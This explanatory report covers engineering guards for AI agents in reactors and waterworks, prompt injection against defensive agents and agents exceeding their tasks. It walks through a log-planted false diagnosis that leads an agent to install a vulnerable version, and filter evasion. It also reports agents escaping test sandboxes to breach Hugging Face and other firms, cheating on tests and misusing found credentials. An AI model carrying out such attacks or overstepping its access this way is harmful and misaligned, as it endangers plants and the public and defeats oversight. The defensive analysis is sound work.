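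Safety equipment can fail too, so engineers work out how much risk each safety function has to remove and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The levels come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. The bands below follow *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

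| SIL | Needed less than once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour | The same rate in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 11,000 to 110,000 years |

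There are two scales because rarely used equipment can be broken for months before anyone notices. For a valve that shuts only in an emergency, the relevant measure is the chance that it is already stuck when one comes. Staff reduce that chance by testing the valve regularly. When a function is needed every week, the next emergency usually arrives before the next test, so the relevant measure is how often the equipment breaks.

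Besides a failure rate, a SIL sets rules for hardware, software, tools and working procedures, and these get stricter at higher levels. Lundteigen explains that the rules are there because the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data. For example, software faults caused by a programmer's misunderstanding don't occur at a predictable rate the way valve wear does.

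### Why a language model can't have a SIL

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and, according to Lundteigen, doesn't permit AI in safety functions. The reactor's safety function shows why. Its specification is one sentence (above 95°C, shut the feed and open the cooling), and an engineer can check every line of the program against it. A language model has no such specification because its behaviour comes from its training data. Nobody can review its parameters the way they review code, and it may respond differently the next time the reactor overheats.

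A long record of successful tests would not be enough to meet the standard, even leaving aside how many tests that would take. The standard also requires evidence that the designers avoided mistakes and that the function is simple enough for people to understand and check fully.

In the 1980s, many specialists had similar doubts about using PLCs in safety systems. They understood relays, but software was harder to inspect and easier to change, and its faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, helped settle how to use programmable equipment safely. AI may follow the same path, but PLC programs had the advantage that engineers could read them.

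ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, begins to fill the gap. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies any use of AI near a safety function partly by how well engineers can verify the technology. Class I technology fits the existing standards, Class II needs extra methods, and for Class III no known methods would reduce the risk enough. A large language model very likely belongs in Class III.

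TR 5469 also classifies AI by how closely it is involved with the safety function. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B it only helps to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety system but can affect it, for example by changing how often the system has to act. At level D, it is separated and controlled well enough to have no effect on the safety function. TR 5469 offers no adequate method for Class III technology at levels A to C, but allows any class at level D under existing safety methods.

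An agent that adjusts the reactor's temperature starts at level C, because the safety system has to respond to its mistakes. To justify using the agent, the plant has to move it as close to level D as possible. How close it gets depends on the equipment around the agent rather than on the model.

The report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. The German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, includes the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI-controlled system safe. The British standards body, BSI, adds that the series will consider how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 contains the examples, which plants may need most. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

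### Putting a guard between the agent and the plant

The Simplex architecture, the main design for using a controller that nobody can verify, is about as old as programmable safety systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on systems where failure would be dangerous. An untrusted high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches control to a simple, safe controller when necessary. In a plant that uses an AI agent, the agent is the untrusted controller and the monitor is the guard, a simple, separately verified program that blocks or replaces any command outside set limits.

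Engineers call this wider family of designs runtime assurance because the checks work while the system is running. A similar device in reinforcement learning is called a safety shield. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that plants need runtime assurance as well as testing because no amount of testing or verification beforehand can guarantee that a learned controller will do only what its designers anticipated.

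The safety argument concerns the guard, so a plant could replace the model without redoing it. This is useful because AI companies release new models every few months, while a plant may spend longer than that reviewing a single change. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying these systems makes the safety argument depend on the model again. This could happen if engineers measure how many unsafe commands a guard catches using one model's mistakes, because the figure may not hold for a new model that makes different ones.

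The guard also has to act early enough. If the reactor is warming by half a degree a minute and full cooling takes four minutes to work, the temperature will rise another two degrees after the guard intervenes. To keep the reactor below 90°C, the guard must intervene before it reaches 88°C. A controller's region of attraction is the set of conditions from which it can reliably recover. A guard is safe only if it hands control to the safe controller while the plant is still inside that controller's region.

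This makes every guard a compromise. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) compares two kinds. A safety filter alters each command just enough to make it safe, but it can cause chattering, in which the output switches rapidly back and forth. A Simplex guard leaves commands alone until it has to take over completely, but if engineers can prove only a small region safe, it will often interrupt a controller that was doing no harm. TR 5469 describes the extreme case, in which the limits are so tight that the AI just imitates the limiter and the plant gains nothing from the AI.

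### One set-point change, step by step

The reactor normally runs at 80°C. The agent proposes 84°C to finish the batch sooner. The guard allows set points between 70°C and 85°C and limits changes to 1°C every ten minutes.

1. **Authority and evidence.** The guard checks that the agent may change this set point today and that its thermometer readings are recent.
2. **Range.** 84°C is within the limits.
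3. **Rate.** A jump of four degrees is too fast, so the guard turns it into a 40-minute ramp.
4. **Process model.** The guard simulates the next three hours. The cooling water is unusually warm today, and the simulated reactor peaks at 91°C, above the guard's limit of 90°C. The guard rejects the command and tells the agent why.
5. **A second proposal.** The agent asks for 82°C. The simulated peak is 86°C, so the guard accepts.
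6. **Execution.** The guard sends the new set point to the reactor's controller over 20 minutes. The agent has no account on the controller, so it can't go round the guard.
7. **Reversion.** After 15 minutes the reactor is two degrees hotter than the simulation predicted, because deposits on the cooling pipes are trapping heat. The guard stops taking commands from the agent, the conventional controller returns the reactor to 80°C, and an alarm calls the operator.

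If all of this fails, the safety instrumented system still acts at 95°C.

The simulation in step 4 catches a danger that neither simple limit would, but it has to run far enough ahead. If it covered only the first half hour, it might miss the peak. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that language models recommend in plants, doesn't let the model shorten this period. It also treats the checks as separate gates, so a recommendation that fails one of them is ineligible, however good the rest of it is. Permission can narrow during a fault, but a request from the model is never enough to widen it.

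The simulation itself needs testing. TR 5469 recommends comparing simulators with physical tests and examining their assumptions. In the example, the simulation assumed there were no deposits. Because such assumptions can be wrong, the guard keeps comparing the real temperature with the prediction after accepting a command. The reversion in step 7 follows advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which tell operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI systems and to plan how staff will bypass or replace the AI.

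### What experiments have shown

*ADMITBench* scores a model's diagnosis and its recommended action separately, because a model may correctly work out that a reactor has lost cooling and still recommend something dangerous, such as an action that relies on a suspect flow meter. When the evidence is poor, "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as good answers. In one test on a distillation column, the model has to pass the problem to a person because it lacks the authority to act. The first release covers two simulated plants, and Misra and colleagues stress that passing does not certify a model as safe.

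*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) applies a safeguard to machines that process film or foil as it moves between rollers. A language model suggests changes to the controller, and a filter tests each one in simulation before it reaches the machine. The filter checks the operating limits and rejects abrupt changes in torque that could damage the motors. It also rejects changes that are safe but make control worse, since a language model can't be relied on to notice the problem as an experienced engineer would. The filter also prepares a way to restore the old settings.

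A language model can adjust a conventional controller instead of replacing it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, rates this as the best compromise between capability and guarantees, because the controller keeps its proven properties and engineers can limit how much the model changes it.

Jäger and colleagues tested a guard on a path-following mobile robot. The untrusted controller had learned by imitating examples, and the guard could choose among several safe controllers according to the situation. The robot stayed safe even when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. This is good evidence that the method works for those faults, but it may not carry over to reactors, because a robot can usually stop, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after its controller fails.

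The longest industrial record is still from Yokkaichi, where fixed limits and separate protection equipment surround the learned controller. The record is encouraging for the combination of controller, limits and protection equipment, but it is weaker evidence for the limits themselves, because they would seldom have had to stop a bad move if the controller seldom proposed one. A plant that wants to rely on its guard needs to measure, on its own process, what share of unsafe commands the guard lets through.

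### What a guard misses

A guard that checks commands one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. For example, the agent might raise the reactor's temperature to 85°C and later reduce the cooling flow to 60%. Each command is allowed, but together they could start a runaway reaction. The guard should therefore simulate the plant's condition after each command, including the effects of earlier commands that haven't finished.

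Safe states can conflict in the same way. Two reactors may each be able to vent safely into the same flare, the burner that disposes of escaping gas, but not at the same time. Lundteigen notes that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, requires engineers to list individually safe states that create a new hazard when they occur together. This list is more important when one agent controls several units, because the agent may stop both reactors for the same reason.

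Rapid switching between two controllers can make a process swing more and more widely, even when each controller would keep it steady on its own. *Large Language Models in the Loop* finds that researchers have hardly analysed this problem for switches that a language model triggers. A simple precaution is to keep the plant on its conventional controller for a minimum time after each reversion from the agent, and to let only a person reconnect the agent after the second reversion.

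False sensor data can make even a perfectly programmed guard fail. If the thermometer reads 80°C when the mixture is at 90°C, the simulation starts from the wrong temperature and approves commands it should reject. A second thermometer of a different type helps, as does checking how much heat the cooling water carries away, because a reactor at 90°C warms the water more than one at 80°C.

The hardest failures to prevent come from hazards that nobody listed. Process engineers usually look for these hazards in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which specialists go through the plant and ask what would happen if a flow or temperature were too high or too low, or if a flow reversed. An old study may have assumed that people change a set point twice a day, while an agent might change it 50 times a day, so the plant should repeat the study and consider the agent as a possible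 cause of every deviation.

An agent may also get a rejected command past the guard by trying variations of it. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 18%. The guard should limit the number of attempts and treat repeated rejections as a reason to disconnect the agent.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate how well several protections work together by multiplying their failure probabilities. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a valve closes unexpectedly about once a year and pressure builds up in a tank. A safety function that fails one time in 100, backed by a relief valve that fails one time in 10, reduces the expected frequency of an accident to once in 1,000 years.

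The same method works for an agent. Suppose the reactor's agent issues one unsafe command a week, the guard misses 1% of them, and the safety instrumented system fails in 1% of the cases that reach it:

52 × 0.01 = 0.52 demands a year on the safety system

0.52 × 0.01 = 0.0052 accidents a year, or one in about 190 years

Without the guard, all 52 commands would reach the safety system, which engineers designed on the assumption that it would have to act less than once a year. The accident rate would then depend on the reason for the 1% failure rate. If the safety system's valve sticks about once in 50 years and staff test it annually, it will stay stuck for six months on average, which is 1% of the time. That is acceptable when emergencies are rare, but with an unsafe command every week, the first one after the valve sticks would cause an accident, so there would be an accident about every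 50 years. If the system instead fails because it can't cope with 1% of the commands, there would be an accident about every two years.

One accident in 190 years may still be too many. A company with 20 such reactors would expect one roughly every ten years, and Lundteigen's example of a possible tank explosion uses a target of one in 10,000 years. The plant could reach that target by improving only the guard, so that it misses one unsafe command in 5,200, or by keeping the same guard and using an agent that issues one unsafe command a year instead of one a week. The agent's quality therefore still matters, even though the safety argument can't depend on trusting it.

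The assumption that the guard misses only 1% of wrong commands is also hard to justify. An analyst normally credits an ordinary control system with stopping at most 90% of dangerous events, and none of those it starts itself. If the guard is a program in that system, the calculation should leave at least 5.2 demands a year, far above the design assumption. To claim more than 90%, the plant has to build the guard as a safety function. Because the guard has to act every week, the safety integrity level (SIL) scale for frequently used functions applies. A guard that misses 1% lets a wrong command through about every two years, but even SIL 1, the lowest level, allows no more than one dangerous failure in 11 years. To meet SIL 1, the guard would have to miss fewer than about one command in 600.

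All these multiplications assume that the guard and the safety system fail independently. Suppose that, to save money, the plant lets the guard read the safety system's thermometer, and that this thermometer reads too low for a total of nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time. During those hours, the guard approves unsafe commands and the safety system doesn't react to the heat:

52 × 0.001 = 0.052 accidents a year, or one in about 19 years

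The shared thermometer causes only a tenth of each layer's failures, but it makes accidents about ten times as frequent as first calculated. Other shared causes can be worse. If the same engineer set both limits and underestimated the heat of the reaction, both layers will fail on the first command for which that error matters. An intruder who can reprogram both layers from one workstation can disable them at any time. The safety system therefore needs its own sensors and network, and limits that different people have checked. It should also have no account that the agent can use.

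### When isolating a device removes protection

A defensive agent can cause physical harm by isolating a device, even if it never changes a set point. Suppose a waterworks has a chlorine sensor downstream of its dosing pump. When the chlorine reading is too high, the sensor signals the pump's controller to stop dosing. The site is old, so this signal travels over the same network as all other traffic. An agent detects an intruder sending commands to the controller and proposes to isolate the controller from the network. This would block the intruder, but it would also block the signal that prevents an overdose.

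The result depends on how the controller treats a lost signal. If it keeps using the last reading, it will continue dosing with no protection against an overdose. If it stops dosing as a precaution while the supply pumps keep running, untreated water may reach the town, even though each action is safe on its own.

The guard for such an agent can use a table that engineers prepare for each connection. The table lists the safety functions that use the connection, what the device does when it loses contact, and what staff must have in place before the agent cuts the connection. If a safety function depends on the connection, the guard blocks the agent from cutting it and suggests a smaller action, such as disconnecting the workstation that the intruder is using. Engineers can test the entries by unplugging each connection during a planned shutdown. The limit on how many stations the agent may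 disconnect serves as a rate check.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a more ambitious gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is right is still probabilistic. A large cloud system may need such a gate because it changes too often for anyone to maintain a table. A waterworks with a few dozen controllers that stay in place for decades can use a table instead, and an engineer can check every line of it.

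Returning to a safe state is harder at the waterworks than in the reactor. The reactor's guard could return to 80°C because the plant had run safely at that temperature for years. Restoring the waterworks' network to its previous state lets the intruder back in. Its engineers need to prepare a different fallback, perhaps with the dosing pump under local control, a technician reading a separate chlorine meter, and enough water in the tank to supply the town until the technician arrives.

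## Protecting the agent from attackers

A guard limits the damage from an agent's mistakes, but an attacker may be able to choose which mistakes the agent makes. A defensive agent is an attractive target because it reads text that attackers can write and can act on it. For example, when somebody fails to log in to a utility's remote-access server, the server records the user name they typed. That name can be a whole sentence, which the agent will read when it investigates the failed login. Attackers can also write emails, support tickets, file names and the parts of web requests that end up in error logs.

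A language model receives all of this as text, alongside the utility's own instructions. Developers train models to put the utility's instructions first, but nothing inside the model strictly separates those instructions from the rest of the text. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that an agent reads, and the agent follows that text as if it were an instruction.

A successful injection lets the attacker use the agent's permissions, for example to suspend accounts or cut off a workstation. It may also expose the information the agent holds about the site. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting a plant's operating data in one place helps attackers plan more precise damage to the physical process.

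### From a log entry to a harmful repair

Suppose the water utility lets an agent repair faults on its remote-access server. An attacker scans the server from the internet, finds out which software it runs and sends it hundreds of faulty requests. The server logs each error along with part of the request. In that part, the attacker has falsely written that the current version of the software causes the errors and recommended going back to an older one.

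The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent. The agent reads the log and finds a cause and a remedy that seem to fit. It confirms that the server runs the version in question, then installs the older one. The older version has a well-known security flaw, which the attacker exploits to take over the server that contractors use to reach the pumping stations. The attacker doesn't need a password, and the records show an authorised agent repairing a fault.

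*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) is the first security analysis of AI agents used for IT operations, known in the industry as AIOps. The researchers built a tool that runs the whole attack automatically, with no prior knowledge of the target, and tested it on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system, all running in a laboratory. The attack planted text that recommended one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious software source, reverting to a vulnerable version or weakening a security setting.

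Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agent adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of them. The most resistant combination, GPT-4.1 in an agent design that supervises its own workflow, still did so in 82% of its trials.

The researchers also tried ten standard injection prompts, which tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. None of them worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those trials. The false diagnoses succeeded because they seemed to help the agent with its existing task.

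Human approval is a weaker safeguard here than it seems. The agents often filled out the false diagnosis with accurate details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. A duty engineer who checked those details would find them correct and might approve the repair. To catch the attack, the engineer would have to check the repair itself, for example by looking up whether the supplier recommends the older version.

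Both models are old now, and the test systems resembled internet businesses rather than plants. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on security agents too, because those agents read similar logs, but did not test any. Many OT records contain only numbers, which leaves an attacker less room to plant text, but this may not help much. In the hotel system, the planted text could reach the agent only inside web addresses, which garbled it, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

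### Results on newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with AI developers, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, and its final reply gave no sign of it.

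The participants succeeded 8,648 times, with some successes against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition.

These rates don't predict how often a real agent would fail. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out. But the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other competition models 44% to 81% of the time, so keeping the choice of model secret would not protect a utility much.

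By autumn 2026, the competition's attacks had largely stopped working on the best models. Fewer than 1% succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from 16 agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, these agents had up to 320 tries at making a model use a tool unrelated to its task. The table shows how often they succeeded when running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

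| Model under attack | Scenarios lost within 150 tries | Scenarios lost within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attackers' aims were harmless, such as logging somebody's blood pressure, so a model might have refused dangerous requests more often. Kurakin and colleagues had also switched off Google's defences around its Gemini models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with a budget of only 25 tries. That test used different scenarios and a different attacking model, so it doesn't show how much the defences helped.

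Every defender did worse against a more capable attacking model. When the attackers ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all or nearly all of their attacks within 150 tries. A utility's agent can therefore become easier to hijack when somebody releases a more capable model, even if the utility changes nothing.

The attackers needed to see the result of each try, which a real utility's agent would not usually show. An attacker could instead practise on the same commercial model, since anyone can pay to use it. Seeing the model's reasoning also helped the attackers, so an agent that answers tickets should leave its reasoning out of its replies.

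The last three models in the table are open-weight, and smaller open-weight models have also been vulnerable to injections. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in documents that models used to write compliance paperwork. The injections succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and more than 83% against each of three small open-weight models. A plant that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep its data private may therefore have an agent that outsiders can hijack more easily.

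### Why filtering the text is not enough

One defence is a filter that looks for malicious instructions and removes them before the agent reads the text. Pasquini and colleagues tested three such detectors on their false diagnoses. The detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed every one, and a third, from academic researchers, missed 85%. None of them flagged harmless text, so keeping a filter has little downside and may stop cruder attacks.

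Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attackers who changed their text when an attack failed. According to a summary by Kurakin and colleagues, twelve defences that had kept attack success rates near zero let more than 90% of these attacks through.

Honest and malicious text can be identical. An engineer or an attacker might write in a maintenance log that the new software is faulty and the old version should be reinstalled. A filter that checks only the text can't tell the two entries apart, because they differ only in who wrote them and whether that person is authorised to order the change.

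A utility also can't rely on the model to detect and report an attack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested injections in several kinds of data. About a fifth of attacks succeeded on average, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

### Other ways to take control

A log entry soon scrolls out of view, so an attacker may prefer to plant text where the agent will keep finding it. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes attacks on records of past incidents and on runbooks, the written procedures for handling incidents. An attacker who alters these documents can bias every later diagnosis. An attacker can also flood the collection they belong to with documents that make the agent refuse to answer when staff need it most.

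Machine-learning models can learn from false data in the same way. If an intruder edits the historian so that a failing pump's vibration appears normal, the next version of the maintenance model may fail to detect that fault. A plant can require a second person to approve changes to runbooks and training data, although this delays genuine corrections.

Attackers can also reach the agent through its tools. A connector is a program that links the agent to another system, such as a ticket database, and whatever it returns goes straight into the text the model reads. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to real ones, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with plain descriptions in a standard format.

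An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can send commands directly, without having to fool the model, and those commands will appear in the logs as the agent's. The theft is easier if several agents share a key or if the key never changes.

People with ordinary access can also misuse an agent that has more access than they do, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier Gray Swan competition, gives an example of a user persuading an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. At the water utility, a contractor who can't change the firewall might file a ticket asking the agent to open a connection for an urgent job. The request needs no hidden text, and the contractor may believe it is reasonable.

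### Limiting whom the agent can act for, and when

A utility should first give each agent its own identity, consisting of a cryptographic key that no person or other agent uses and an entry in a register of permitted tasks. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to refuse any key that isn't on the register. Staff can then shut down one hijacked agent without stopping the others, and use logs to trace what it did. The trace is trustworthy only if the agent can't write to those logs.

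Managing the keys takes staff time, and many old controllers can't check them, so a gateway in front of the controllers has to do it. Standards are at an early stage. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* invites comments on a concept paper about agent identity. Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still acts under that identity.

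Short-lived credentials make theft less useful. If the agent has to obtain a new credential every 15 minutes, a stolen one works for at most 15 minutes. This is only partial protection, since attackers in Elastic's data used stolen credentials after an average of eight minutes. Short-lived credentials also make the agent depend on the server that issues them, so if that server fails during an attack, the agent stops too.

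Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. A program outside the model should check this access at every action, because a permission can outlast the reason for it. In one example from the Five Eyes agencies, a company connects a third-party scheduling tool to its customer support agent and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the tool can then use the old approval to reach sensitive account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

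When the agent acts on a ticket, the permission check should allow only actions that both the agent and the ticket's author may take. If a contractor isn't allowed to change the firewall, the agent can't change it for them. This solves much of the confused deputy problem, but somebody has to keep the permissions up to date, and a missing one may block a necessary action in an emergency.

A permission check can't stop a harmful action that the agent is allowed to take. In the attack on the remote-access server, the agent had permission to install software. If it had been allowed to install only versions that the utility's engineers had approved, the check would have blocked the repair.

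*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cloud engineering system that combines identity, permission checks, narrowly defined powers and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified change or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. This is encouraging evidence that agents can work under such controls, but failing in an orderly way is easier than resisting a determined attacker.

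### Separating untrusted text from commands

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which hides from the agent any log text that outsiders can write. Before the agent goes live, the defender sends a unique marker word through every public entry point and searches the logs for it to find where an attacker could write. The software makes a template for each of these places and uses it to replace outsiders' text with a label such as "User#12" whenever the agent requests a log. The same user name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused 40 errors. Staff can still read the original log.

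AIOpsShield blocked every attack when the researchers repeated their tests, and it had almost no effect on the agent's ordinary work. With no attack under way, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs (three at each of 12 tasks) with the defence and in 18 without it. However, the researchers reused their original attacks instead of designing new ones to get round the defence. AIOpsShield also leaves open any entry point that the defender overlooks, and it can't protect against poisoned runbooks or a compromised tool.

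A security agent may lose more than an IT repair agent, because it sometimes needs the attacker's own words, such as a command that an intruder typed. The utility could have a separate model with no tools read the raw text and fill in a form with the account, device, time and type of event. The agent that takes action would see only the form. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a similar division between "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. An injection could still put a false value in the form, but it couldn't add a command if the form has no free-text box. The agent would also miss any detail that the form has no place for.

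Fixed tool interfaces protect the step where the agent's decision becomes an action. The agents in the AIOps tests could type commands directly into the system, so the attacker could use text to recommend almost any action. A utility can instead give the agent a tool that does one thing, such as suspending an account, and accepts only accounts on a list. The agent then couldn't follow the false advice about software versions, because it would have no tool for changing them.

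The drawback is that the agent can't handle an incident if nobody has built a tool for it, and engineers have to test each tool they add. Attackers can still provoke the agent into taking the actions that remain, so the utility still needs its limits on how many of them the agent may take without asking.

### Letting data out of the plant, and a few commands in

An advisory agent doesn't need a connection into the plant. The water utility could follow the outbound-only design that CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer by giving the agent a copy of the plant's historian. Every minute, a program in the OT network would send tank levels, pump states, alarms and controller logs to this copy in the business network. The agent would read the copy and show its recommendations to the duty engineer, who would enter any command at an OT workstation using their own account.

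An attacker who took complete control of this agent could steal the copied data and give the engineer bad advice, but could not send anything to a pump. The network blocks that access, so the protection would hold even if every injection succeeded.

A data diode enforces this flow in hardware, because one side can only send and the other can only receive. A firewall that allows only outgoing connections is cheaper but weaker, since replies come back over the same connection and a flaw in the program that receives them could let an attacker in. With either device, the agent can't query a controller for more detail, so engineers must decide in advance which data it will need.

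The remote-access server is outside the OT network, so the agent could still suspend the contractor's account there and close the session. But in the 2:40 a.m. incident, the workstation kept sending traffic to the pumping station's controller after the session closed. To disconnect the workstation, the agent has to send a message into the OT network, which a diode that only carries data out prevents.

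The utility therefore needs a separate return path, which should carry as little as possible. A small gateway inside OT could accept only requests to disconnect a workstation, each with the workstation's number, an expiry time and a signature made with the agent's key. The gateway would look up the connection in the engineers' table of safety functions and then do the disconnecting itself. The agent would have no account in OT, and only a person could reconnect a workstation.

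If the utility has 12 engineering workstations, the agent can make only 12 different requests, one to disconnect each workstation. Engineers can test all of them, separately and together, during a planned shutdown, whereas nobody could test everything an agent might do with a login to the OT network. At worst, a hijacked agent could disconnect all 12 workstations, but the pumps would keep running. The gateway can lower that limit to two by requiring a person's approval for any more. If the utility can't manage for a night with two workstations disconnected, it should leave the decision to the duty engineer and do without the return path.

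## When the agent goes beyond its task

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. People usually describe a goal in a few words and give the agent more access than the goal requires. The agent may then reach the goal in a way they would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

Sometimes the agent misreads the goal. Suppose a factory planner tells it to "clear line 3 by Friday", meaning that the line should finish its open orders. The agent cancels the orders, which also leaves the line clear.

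An agent can also meet its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. In an example from the Five Eyes agencies, an agent disables security updates to maximise uptime. If updating a utility's remote-access server takes two hours a month, skipping every update for a year raises its uptime from 99.7% to 100% but leaves a year's worth of known flaws unpatched. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls this specification gaming and gives a real example in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

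Agents may also use access that nobody meant them to use. Suppose the water utility asks its agent why a tank reading is missing, and the agent finds an engineer's password in an old maintenance note and logs in to the controller to look. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a similar case that the security company NordLayer observed in an office. A coding assistant needed one access token, but the file that held it also contained production passwords. The assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. When a new copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant searched the computer's settings and exposed more passwords.

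### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They bypassed both restrictions and searched for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

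Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was trying to complete a test, parts of which may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

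Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring also covered how they had found it. Many therefore carried on with the intrusion for days, which gained them nothing. Cheating of some kind is common in these tests, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Some agents refused to take part. Another paused after noting that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A plant that runs several agents should therefore accept approvals only from an account that belongs to a person and that no agent can use.

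Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of events before and after that week therefore depends mainly on OpenAI.

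### Breaches in other companies' tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its cyber tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In all four cases, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

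In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

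Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The company has since withdrawn that explanation. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

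In 10 of 122 runs of one AISI challenge in July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising".

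### How far these results apply to ordinary products

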